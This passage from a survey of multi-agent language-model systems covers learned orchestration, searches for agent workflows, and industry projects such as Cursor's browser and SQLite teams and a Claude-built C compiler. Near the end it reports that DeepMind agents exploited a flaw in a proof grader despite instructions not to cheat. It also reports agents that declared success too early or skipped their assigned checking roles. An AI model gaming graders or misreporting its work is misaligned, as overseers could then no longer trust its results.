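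Training barely helped the mixed team of small models, which got worse at arithmetic and software. The small teams also relied on a much larger model, since the policy started from one with 70 billion parameters, five times as many as the largest agent in their pool.

Token use fell during training in almost all settings. With large models, the policy learned to stop earlier. With small models, it called about as many agents as before but chose ones that used fewer tokens.

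Early in training, the agents often worked in several separate chains. Later, the policy used fewer paths, concentrated the work on a few "hub" agents and returned to the same agents more often. Unlike a one-way chain, returning to an agent lets a solver revise its answer after a critic has read it.

Dang and colleagues attribute the improvement to these compact, cyclic structures. The structures are compact partly because the reward penalises every step. The policy also changed which agents it used as it changed the structure, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed. A fixed team with the same compact cycles would be a useful comparison.

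The researchers trained the puppeteer on only 200 examples, which they say may have been too few for harder tasks. Training also left the agents themselves unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that the agents' existing skills therefore limit what the puppeteer can gain.

Agents can also learn to take turns without a central policy. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), each agent learns to bid for the next turn. On a task that involved crafting an iron pickaxe, the agents earned an average reward of 41.5. The same trained agents earned 25.4 under the best alternative way of assigning turns. Training only the agents' actions gave 27.2 and training only their bidding gave 21.5, so most of the benefit came from learning both.

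### Searching for a better procedure

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) produced one of the two software-designed procedures that a single agent could also carry out. It searches for a procedure before the real work begins, representing each candidate as a short program that calls a language model. The search starts with a single call and builds a tree of variations using a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs.

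In each round, the system picks one of the best procedures so far, and a model changes one thing about it, such as a prompt or a review step. The system runs the new version five times on practice problems and records whether the change helped. If *n* procedures have scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and the best score is *s*_max, procedure *i* has the following chance of being the next to change:

*P*(*i*) = 0.2/*n* + 0.8 × exp(0.4(*s*ᵢ − *s*_max)) / Σⱼ exp(0.4(*s*ⱼ − *s*_max))

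The first part gives every candidate an equal chance, and the second favours candidates with high scores. The blank starting version always remains a candidate, so the search can start again from it if a line of development is unpromising.

Records of a search on school mathematics show how small changes can do harm. In round 5, the model added a reviewer that altered answers without reasoning about them, and accuracy fell. In round 14, it added a step that rephrased each problem but put too much emphasis on discounts.

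After 20 rounds, AFlow's procedures averaged 80.3% on six tests with GPT-4o mini, compared with 72.8% for a direct answer and 76.0% for the best hand-designed method, a vote among five answers. The gain over a direct answer was large for short Python programs (71.8% to 83.4%) but small for school mathematics (92.7% to 93.5%), where there was little room to improve.

If a search for a better procedure costs *D* and the resulting procedure saves *s* per task, the search pays for itself after *D*/*s* tasks. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) studied systems in which a model repeatedly designs new agents. With design costs included, these agents cost less than human-designed ones on only two datasets, and only after more than 15,000 examples. On the other datasets, the improvement never justified the design cost. Showing the designing model all its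 earlier attempts also worked worse than showing it none.

Newer methods are meant to search more widely or more efficiently. *AgentFactory* (September 2026) adjusts the parameters of the underlying models as well as the procedure, whereas AFlow keeps the models fixed. AgentFactory outperformed methods that change only the procedure.

*Agent-UCT* (2026) chooses what to test next based partly on how many tokens each trial uses. In a search for the best of 61,344 possible procedures for answering questions from documents, it did better than AFlow in all five pairs of runs with limits of 24 and 32 million weighted tokens, but in only three with a limit of 16 million. AFlow was at a disadvantage because it used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to propose changes, whereas the original version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

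The original search loop is still in use. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (October 2026) runs it with GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano to study what kinds of procedure it finds.

### Changing one part of a team at a time

A search can find a good team without revealing why it is good. Chen and colleagues, who moved the "accountable" label from a team's chair to its critic, built their system, IMACS, to make such causes easier to find. It separates three choices:

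- The team consists of the roles, the model behind each role and the agent that is accountable for the result.
- The coordination mechanism is one of Mintzberg's five.
- The algorithm, such as voting or debate, turns the agents' contributions into one answer.

A designer can change any of these without rewriting the others, so the researchers could predict when the accountable label would matter by checking which algorithms use it. They could also measure chance variation under voting and debate, where moving the label makes no real difference. Scores in a single run still differed by an average of 0.17 between versions of the team with the label in different places. Each score came from ten questions, so one lucky answer changed it by 0.1.

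When the accountable agent writes the final answer, moving the label raised the score by 0.08 in one set of runs and 0.14 in another on the same test. Both gains are smaller than this measured noise, so the evidence for a real effect is their consistent direction. Under a similar algorithm in which the coordinator always writes the answer, scores varied by about as much but in no consistent direction.

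The researchers expected the team to do best when the stronger model wrote the answer. Across three repeats of the three tests, this held in one test the first time, all three the second time and one the third time. The pattern changed again when they used other models. A designer therefore can't choose the accountable agent from the models' individual scores and has to try the alternatives.

The noise also weakens Chen and colleagues' broader claim that organisation matters. Their evidence is that switching between three ready-made teams changed scores by up to 0.20 under the same algorithm. But these were single runs with ten questions, and the difference is barely larger than the one between identical teams.

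No algorithm clearly beat the strongest single model on any of the five tests. The largest lead was 0.54 to 0.53, on questions that combine several facts. The strongest single model varied by test.

### A router that learns from simulated results

IMACS also has a router that chooses an algorithm for each task. It describes the task with simple features, such as its length and the number of questions it contains. It then estimates the reward for each algorithm and adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried on similar tasks. The reward in the main test was

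quality − 0.3 × cost

In a run of 400 tasks, the router chose the best algorithm for 82% of the last 50. Its average reward was 0.708, compared with 0.669 for always using the best single algorithm and 0.754 for choosing the best one for each task.

A program generated the quality scores from trends in earlier research, without any language model doing the tasks. It gave each type of task one clearly best algorithm, which for programming was an agent that learns from its own errors. But in the trials with real models, every algorithm tested on HumanEval got a perfect score. The 82% therefore shows that the router can learn a clear pattern, but is not evidence that real tasks contain one.

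The router also ran on 18 real tasks. It mostly chose one algorithm that uses little compute, and its quality score averaged 0.68. The test included no other method for comparison. The router never changed the team, so it has learned only one part of an organisation.

### Historical governments as teams of agents

The structures to choose from can also come from history. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) models teams of agents on seven political institutions and compares them with a single agent. The table shows their average scores, in per cent, on 23 tasks such as managing a calendar, drafting emails and researching on the web.

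| Institution | How the agents work | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Chain with an observer | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union | Chain | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Longer chain | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | A reviewer can send plans back | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| United States | Five reviewers can end the task | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
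| Edo Japan | Separate units work in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven agents vote on a proposal | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

Each model did best with a different institution. The Tang team came first with MiniMax and last with Gemini. With Kimi, the Tang team's reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without approval. The researchers' software has an optional rule that forces approval after a set number of rejections, which could have ended these loops. Loops don't explain the team's last place with Gemini, where it averaged only 5.6 steps.

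The gaps were much smaller on a harder test with 104 tasks, where 8 to 12 points separated the best and worst systems for each model. With MiniMax, Tang scored slightly below the single agent, and the Edo team scored below the single agent with two of the three models.

The Qin-Han chain's results are less striking but more dependable: it beat the single agent with all three models on both tests, by 1.5 to 48 points. It also used more tokens, including nine times as many with MiniMax on the easier test, so the comparison doesn't show that a single agent would have scored lower with the same number of tokens.

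Fei and colleagues attribute the differences to governance structure. But the teams also differed in size, and each agent had a prompt with its own institutional persona and rules. Each combination had only one complete run, and each of the 23 tasks is worth over four points.

Some of the single agent's scores are surprisingly low. Kimi working alone scored 21.7% on the easier tasks, with zero on 18 of them, but 47.3% on the harder ones. The researchers suggest that the two tests require different skills. The agent may also have had trouble with the easier test's tools or answer format, in which case the teams' advantage on that test may be weak evidence about organisation.

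The institutions in Fei and colleagues' experiment didn't evolve, despite the paper's title. They propose a system that would change a team's structure when, for example, a reviewer rejects too much work, but they leave building it to future research.

### Does a learned structure carry over?

A structure that works for only one model or task is expensive, because each change of model or task requires a new search. Zhang and colleagues tested how well AFlow's procedures transfer between models, using 131 HumanEval tasks. The procedure they found with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7% with that model but 90.8% with GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini scored 94.7% with its own procedure and 91.6% with a simple vote among five answers, so the borrowed procedure did no better than voting. DeepSeek-V2.5 scored less than a percentage point lower with GPT-4o mini's procedure than with its own.

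*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested how well a structure that AFlow had learned for one subject worked unchanged on others. The table gives accuracy in per cent with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Test | Learned on the same subject | Learned on law | Learned on yes-or-no questions | Learned on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 61.7 | 61.7 | 38.2 | 62.2 |
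| Detective puzzles | 40.8 | 41.2 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| Facts from several documents | 48.1 | 47.6 | 33.8 | 52.1 |
| Science | 33.0 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 39.0 |
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 66.4 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 73.8 | 68.9 | 73.8 | 73.5 |

The structure learned on law did well on almost every test, and on science and mathematics it beat the structures learned on those subjects. The structure learned on yes-or-no questions did badly on most other tests, partly because a team that has learned to answer "true" or "false" can't answer a multiple-choice question. On every test, training on a mixture of subjects, with the same total number of examples, worked at least about as well as training on the test's own subject.

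So and colleagues report that team structures learned for one subject generally fail to carry over to others, but one of their main examples doesn't support this. They used AgentDropout, a method that removes links from a fully connected team, to learn a structure for law. That structure scored 63.5% on law and averaged 55.8% on other subjects, but the other tests may be harder. On each of them, the law structure scored within four points of the structure learned for that subject, and on two it scored higher.

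The way the teams worked is more worrying. In one case, an agent assigned to extract legal text tried to do physics calculations. In another, an agent that was supposed to check a colleague's answer ignored it and solved the problem again. The final answer could still be right because each model could solve the problem alone. A company that looks only at accuracy might therefore keep paying for a team whose agents aren't doing their assigned jobs.

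*AutoRAS* (2026) gives a more favourable result. Its policies for designing teams scored between 81.7% and 83.7% on a test of general knowledge and between 56.4% and 57.4% on mathematics, whichever of four datasets they had learned from. The policies may have learned principles that apply widely, but the scores would also be similar if the choice of structure made little difference on these tests.

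Another approach is to store what the system has learned as text. *ABSTRAL* (Song, Yue and Pang, 2026) keeps the reasons for a team's design, along with templates for its roles, in a document that the system revises based on successful and failed runs. With this document, a system working in a new field needed one round instead of three to reach the same level. People can also read and correct the document, which they can't easily do with the parameters of a trained policy.

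An orchestrator trained to send mathematics to a particular model hasn't learned when to use a model released later. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) addresses this by separating planning from the choice of agents. A planner splits the task into subtasks without information about the available agents. A matcher gives the planner a short summary of how well the pool as a whole can handle each subtask. The planner then decides whether the subtask needs one agent, a debate or a review, and the matcher picks the agents.

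The matcher judges agents by their results on a fixed set of practice tasks. Its estimate for agent *w* on subtask *s* is

*u*(*w*, *s*) = α₁*o*₁ + α₂*o*₂ + … + αₙ*o*ₙ

where *o* is 1 for each practice task the agent passed and 0 for each one it failed. The weights α add up to 1 and are larger for practice tasks that resemble the subtask. If three similar tasks have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an agent passed the first and last, its estimate is 0.7. The matcher then adjusts its estimates as it sees how real tasks turn out.

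A new agent only has to attempt the practice tasks to join the team. The system remained effective even when it had not trained with any of the agents in the pool, and Wu and Lu did not have to retrain either component.

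## How are large agent teams organised in real projects?

The companies that build large agent teams have mostly worked out how to organise them by trial and error, and they report similar designs. Usually one agent plans, many others carry out narrow assignments, and tests or reviewers catch mistakes. Job titles matter little, and agents rarely hold discussions. Most of these accounts come from firms that sell the models or tools they describe, and few include a proper comparison with a single agent.

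### A lead researcher with helpers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the team of agents behind the research feature of Claude, the company's chatbot. A lead agent reads the user's question, writes a plan and saves it outside its context window. It then starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel and report back. If their findings leave gaps, the lead agent can start more. A separate agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

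In early versions, the lead agent gave assignments as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. Its instructions also include rules for how many agents to use, because it sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent, a comparison takes two to four, and complex research may take more than ten.

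A team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal Anthropic test. But the team probably used far more tokens. An agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate analysis of a web-search test, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens for the task.

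A team of agents may be the most practical way to use a large number of tokens. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a single agent searched slowly, one company after another, and failed. A team divided the companies among its agents and found the answers.

The lead agent can't redirect its subagents while they work, and one slow search can delay the whole team. Anthropic uses a language model to grade the reports, but people also test the system. These testers noticed that early agents tended to choose websites written to rank high in search results over more reliable sources such as academic papers.

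### Cursor's equal agents

Research agents mostly read, so a duplicated search only wastes tokens. Coding agents, however, can overwrite each other's work. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had to deal with this problem when it had a team of agents write a web browser from scratch. Cursor's Wilson Lin describes the attempts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026).

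| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| One agent, repeatedly told to keep going | It lost track of the work and declared success too early |
| Equal agents with a shared file | They waited for one another and avoided hard tasks |
| A planner, an executor, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held up each round, and plans were hard to change |
| One executor that planned and managed everything | It had too many duties, and sometimes stopped its workers or did their work itself |
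| A tree of planners, with workers below them | Cursor kept this design |

The agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a file that only one could lock at a time. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, according to the January post, or one to three, according to the February one. Cursor then tried rejecting any update based on an outdated copy of the file. This was more reliable, but the agents still made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts of the browser.

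In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and has no contact with other workers. When it finishes, it sends its planner a note listing what it did, any concerns and any departures from the instructions.

Cursor also removed an integrator agent that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. It stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, too. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the project while many agents tried to fix it. Lin found that the number of errors stayed small and steady without the rule, though the code needs a final repair before release.

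The team ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Its exact size is unclear. The February post says most runs peaked at several hundred agents, but Lin told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 ran at once during this one.

### Why claiming tasks worked for a compiler

In another project from early 2026, 16 agents coordinated without a planner. Nicholas Carlini describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into processor instructions. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git accepted only the first claim. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes and then deleted its claim.

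The claims may have worked better than Cursor's lock because a forgotten claim blocked one task, whereas a forgotten lock could block every agent. The compiler's agents also had hundreds of small, separate tasks, since each could pick a different failing test. But the two projects used different models, so it isn't certain which difference mattered.

Progress stalled when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, with their compiler. Because this was one large task, all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the agents' compiler had mishandled one or more of those randomly chosen files, so different agents could look for different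 bugs.

The team had no orchestrator, but Carlini did much of a manager's work. He gathered the tests, kept their output short so it wouldn't fill the agents' context windows, and added automatic checks when new features began to break old ones. He also gave some agents special duties, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents read about 14 tokens for every token they wrote. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines and passes 99% of the tests in most test suites. It can build Linux for three types of processor, although it relies on GCC for one start-up stage on x86 processors. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. Near the end, fixes and new features often broke other parts of the compiler, and Carlini could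 not fix several of the remaining faults.

Chris Lattner, an experienced compiler developer, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*.

### Rebuilding a database with a better team

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published by Cursor in July 2026, gives a rare comparison of an old and a new version of the same agent team. Both versions used the same models and had four hours to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and did not know about the tests that would grade their work.

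The new team did better with all four combinations of models. After four hours it passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, compared with 11% to 77% for the old team, and it later passed all of them with every combination. It also wrote much less code. When Claude Fable 5 planned and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, did the work, both teams eventually passed every test, but the old team wrote 64,305 lines of code and the new team wrote 9,908.

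Running on Grok 4.5, the old team had over 70,000 merge conflicts in less than two hours before Cursor stopped it. The new team had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The old team also created three separate packages for SQL, the database query language, because planners duplicated each other's work.

The new team did better than the old Grok 4.5 team even though it made changes far more slowly, so speed does not explain the improvement. Lin writes that Cursor's new version-control system can handle about 1,000 changes per second at its peak, but the new team made only about 1,000 in its first two hours. The old team made changes about 70 times as fast, and most of them were probably wasted effort.

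Cursor had changed several parts of the organisation:

- Planners settle design questions themselves and make sure that no two parts of the project decide the same question. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and the code refers back to them.
- A neutral agent resolves conflicting edits, and another splits up files that have grown too large.
- Several reviewers look at different material. For example, one may see a worker's whole session and another only the code.
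- An agent may deliberately break central code if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that depends on the old design then fails to compile, and the agents working on it find the comment and adapt.
- The agents maintain a short guide for their successors, which every new agent receives at the start.

The neutral agent partly reverses an earlier decision. In January, Lin wrote that workers could resolve conflicts themselves, but by July Cursor had found that workers usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. Unlike the old integrator, the neutral agent handles only conflicts, so other work doesn't have to pass through it.

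Costs ranged from $1,339 to $10,565, depending mainly on which model did the routine work. The workers alone cost $9,373 when GPT-5.5 was both planner and worker, but $411 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned for Composer 2.5 workers. A more capable planner did not guarantee a lower total cost. Fable 5 cost slightly less than Opus 4.8 as a planner, but its workers used several times as many tokens.

Many readers concluded that AI had successfully rewritten SQLite, according to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026). The tests check whether the database answers queries correctly, but not whether it would keep its data safe in a power cut, for example. The models may also have seen SQLite's public source code during training, even though the agents couldn't look it up.

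### Cognition's case for a single writer

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, began by advising against teams. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both agents the full request would help, but they could still choose clashing visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing. Every action involves small decisions that nobody wrote down, so Yan recommends leaving the work to one agent with a continuous record of everything done so far.

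*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes agent teams that work in practice. Usually only one agent changes the code, while the others review or advise. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes submitted by Devin, the company's coding agent, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. Yan does not say how many of the review agent's reports are false alarms.

The reviewer works best when it has not seen the programmer's conversation, which is an exception to Yan's earlier advice to share as much as possible. After hours of work, the programmer's context is full of old commands and abandoned ideas, and models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows. A reviewer with an empty context can also question a bad instruction from the user that the programmer followed without question. The programmer then uses what it knows about the user's wishes to decide which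 criticisms to act on. The tasks in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* were short, so an agent's context had less time to fill up.

Cognition also let a small, cheap model query a stronger one for help. This saved money, but Cognition's SWE-1.5 model was poor at identifying when it needed help and at choosing what to request. The method worked better between two strong models, each of which could pass on the tasks that the other did best.

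For larger projects, a manager Devin now divides the work among several child Devins. The managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and to write as if the children had information they had never received. Yan considers free negotiation among large networks of agents "mostly a distraction".

### Agent teams in products and mathematics

Coding products now offer ready-made teams. Alpha Insights (2026) reports that Anthropic added agent teams to its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2026, with shared tasks, messages between agents and central management. The Chinese company MiniMax describes its version in office terms, with a front office, a back office and sign-off, but the system first decides whether a task needs to be split.

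Google's coding platform, Antigravity, has a team feature with seven roles. In a demonstration in May 2026, a team built an operating system in 12 hours. MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) gives Google's own figures as 93 agents and $916.92, or about $10 per agent, although many reports said there were 96 agents. Google also had a team reproduce a small, playable version of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games.

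In August, Google (2026) announced that Antigravity teams using Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, and the proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The teams also improved two open-source libraries, whose maintainers accepted the changes. The teams run for hours or days and criticise their own work. The announcement doesn't report the number of agents, the cost or any failures. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* (November 2026) reports further results, including some in chemistry, and notes that human experts collaborated on all of them.

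Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, introduced in May 2026, divides labour more clearly. A coordinator agent runs parallel lines of work, such as literature searches, calculations and theorem proving. The system also records failed hypotheses, which can save agents from repeating them. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI co-mathematician*, a mathematician can step in at any time, and agents that get stuck can ask for help.

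In December 2026, Google DeepMind announced that another multi-agent system, Cogentic, had proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* reports that DeepMind checked the result in Lean.

Formal checking suits a large team because every agent's proof has to pass the same test, but the test itself must be sound. When 100 DeepMind agents worked on 71 formal conjectures, one found a flaw in the grader, and a way to exploit it spread through their shared library in 27 minutes, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

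### The projects side by side

| Project | Agents | Who assigns work | What agents share | How results are checked | Cost | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | A lead agent and usually 3–5 subagents at once | The lead agent | Findings and stored files | Citation agent, model judge, human testers | About 15 times the tokens of a chat | Duplicate searches |
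| Cursor's browser | Hundreds, perhaps 2,000 at peak | A tree of planners | Code | Later agents fix errors | Trillions of tokens | Equal agents waited for locks |
| Claude's C compiler | 16 | Agents choose tasks | Code, notes and claims | Test suites, comparison with GCC | Just under $20,000 | All agents fixed the same bug |
| Cognition's Devin | One writer with helpers, or a manager with children | The writer or manager | Selected context | A reviewer with an empty context | – | Overly detailed orders |
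| Cursor's SQLite | – | A tree of planners | Code, design documents and a guide | Several reviewers, then hidden tests | $1,339–$10,565 | Old team's planners duplicated work |
| AI co-mathematician | A coordinator and parallel lines of work | The coordinator | A record of failed ideas | Proofs, input from the user | – | Agents can get stuck |

### Which parts of a company survive?

Most of these teams still plan, but they do so continuously and usually keep planning separate from carrying out the work. Unlike MetaGPT's product manager, Cursor's planners keep receiving notes from workers and can create new tasks in response. In Carlini's team, no agent planned for the others, and the list of failing tests partly served as a plan.

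Tests and reviews also remain, and have become more important as teams have grown. A person can't read everything that hundreds of agents write, so the team needs another way to detect bad changes. Version control also has a larger role than in a human company. It keeps agents' copies separate, shows where they conflict and, in Carlini's project, determined which agent had claimed a task.

Large projects now mostly assign agents duties rather than job titles. Cursor's main roles are planner and worker, and Carlini asked particular agents to remove duplicate code or improve performance. Yan considers prompts such as "you're a senior software engineer" a gimmick and recommends giving the agent the right information instead. MiniMax and Google still describe their products in terms of offices or roles, perhaps partly to make a complicated system easy to understand.

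Agents in coding teams now rarely discuss their work with each other, whereas ChatDev's pairs of agents had to discuss almost every decision. Cursor's workers have no information about each other, and Anthropic's research agents initially distracted each other with too many updates. When agents do need to share a decision, they usually write it down where others will find it.

Chains of handovers between agents have become shorter. In MetaGPT, a request passes through four roles before an agent tests the code. In Cursor's system, a large task may pass through several planners, but each piece then goes to one worker, which carries it out and reports back. Anthropic's subagents can save long results to files and send the lead agent only a reference, so that no agent has to summarise another agent's summary.

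### Missing comparisons and unpublished failures

None of the coding projects shows that a team was better than one agent with the same budget. Carlini didn't test whether one agent could write the compiler with the same $20,000. One agent would probably have taken much longer, but it would also have avoided the conflicts between agents. Cursor compared two versions of a team in its SQLite experiment and gave no scores for a single agent.

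The comparison between Cursor's old and new teams is better evidence that organisation matters, because the models and time limit stayed the same. But Cursor changed planning, reviews, conflict handling and version control at the same time. Lin suspects the reviewers contributed a lot, but confirming this would require an ablation. Lin also left out GPT-5.6 Sol after it fell into runaway loops, so the new design does not work equally well with every model.

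Published accounts are also skewed towards successful projects, since a company whose agents spent $20,000 on a useless compiler would have little reason to write about it. Lin is unusually open about the designs Cursor abandoned, but presents them as steps towards one that worked.

The companies behind these reports also have a commercial interest in what they conclude. Anthropic sells the tokens that agent teams use in large numbers, Cursor's finding that cheap workers are good enough favours its own Composer model, and Cognition's advice matches the way its product Devin works. The reports may still be accurate, and Anthropic and Cursor both describe serious faults in their systems, but the commercial interest makes outside checks, such as Lattner's review of the compiler, valuable.

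The choice of projects may matter even more. Yan points out that the browser and the compiler have simple criteria for success that software can check. A company's billing system may have no such test, and customers may disagree about what it should do. Large teams may therefore do worse on ordinary software than on these two projects.
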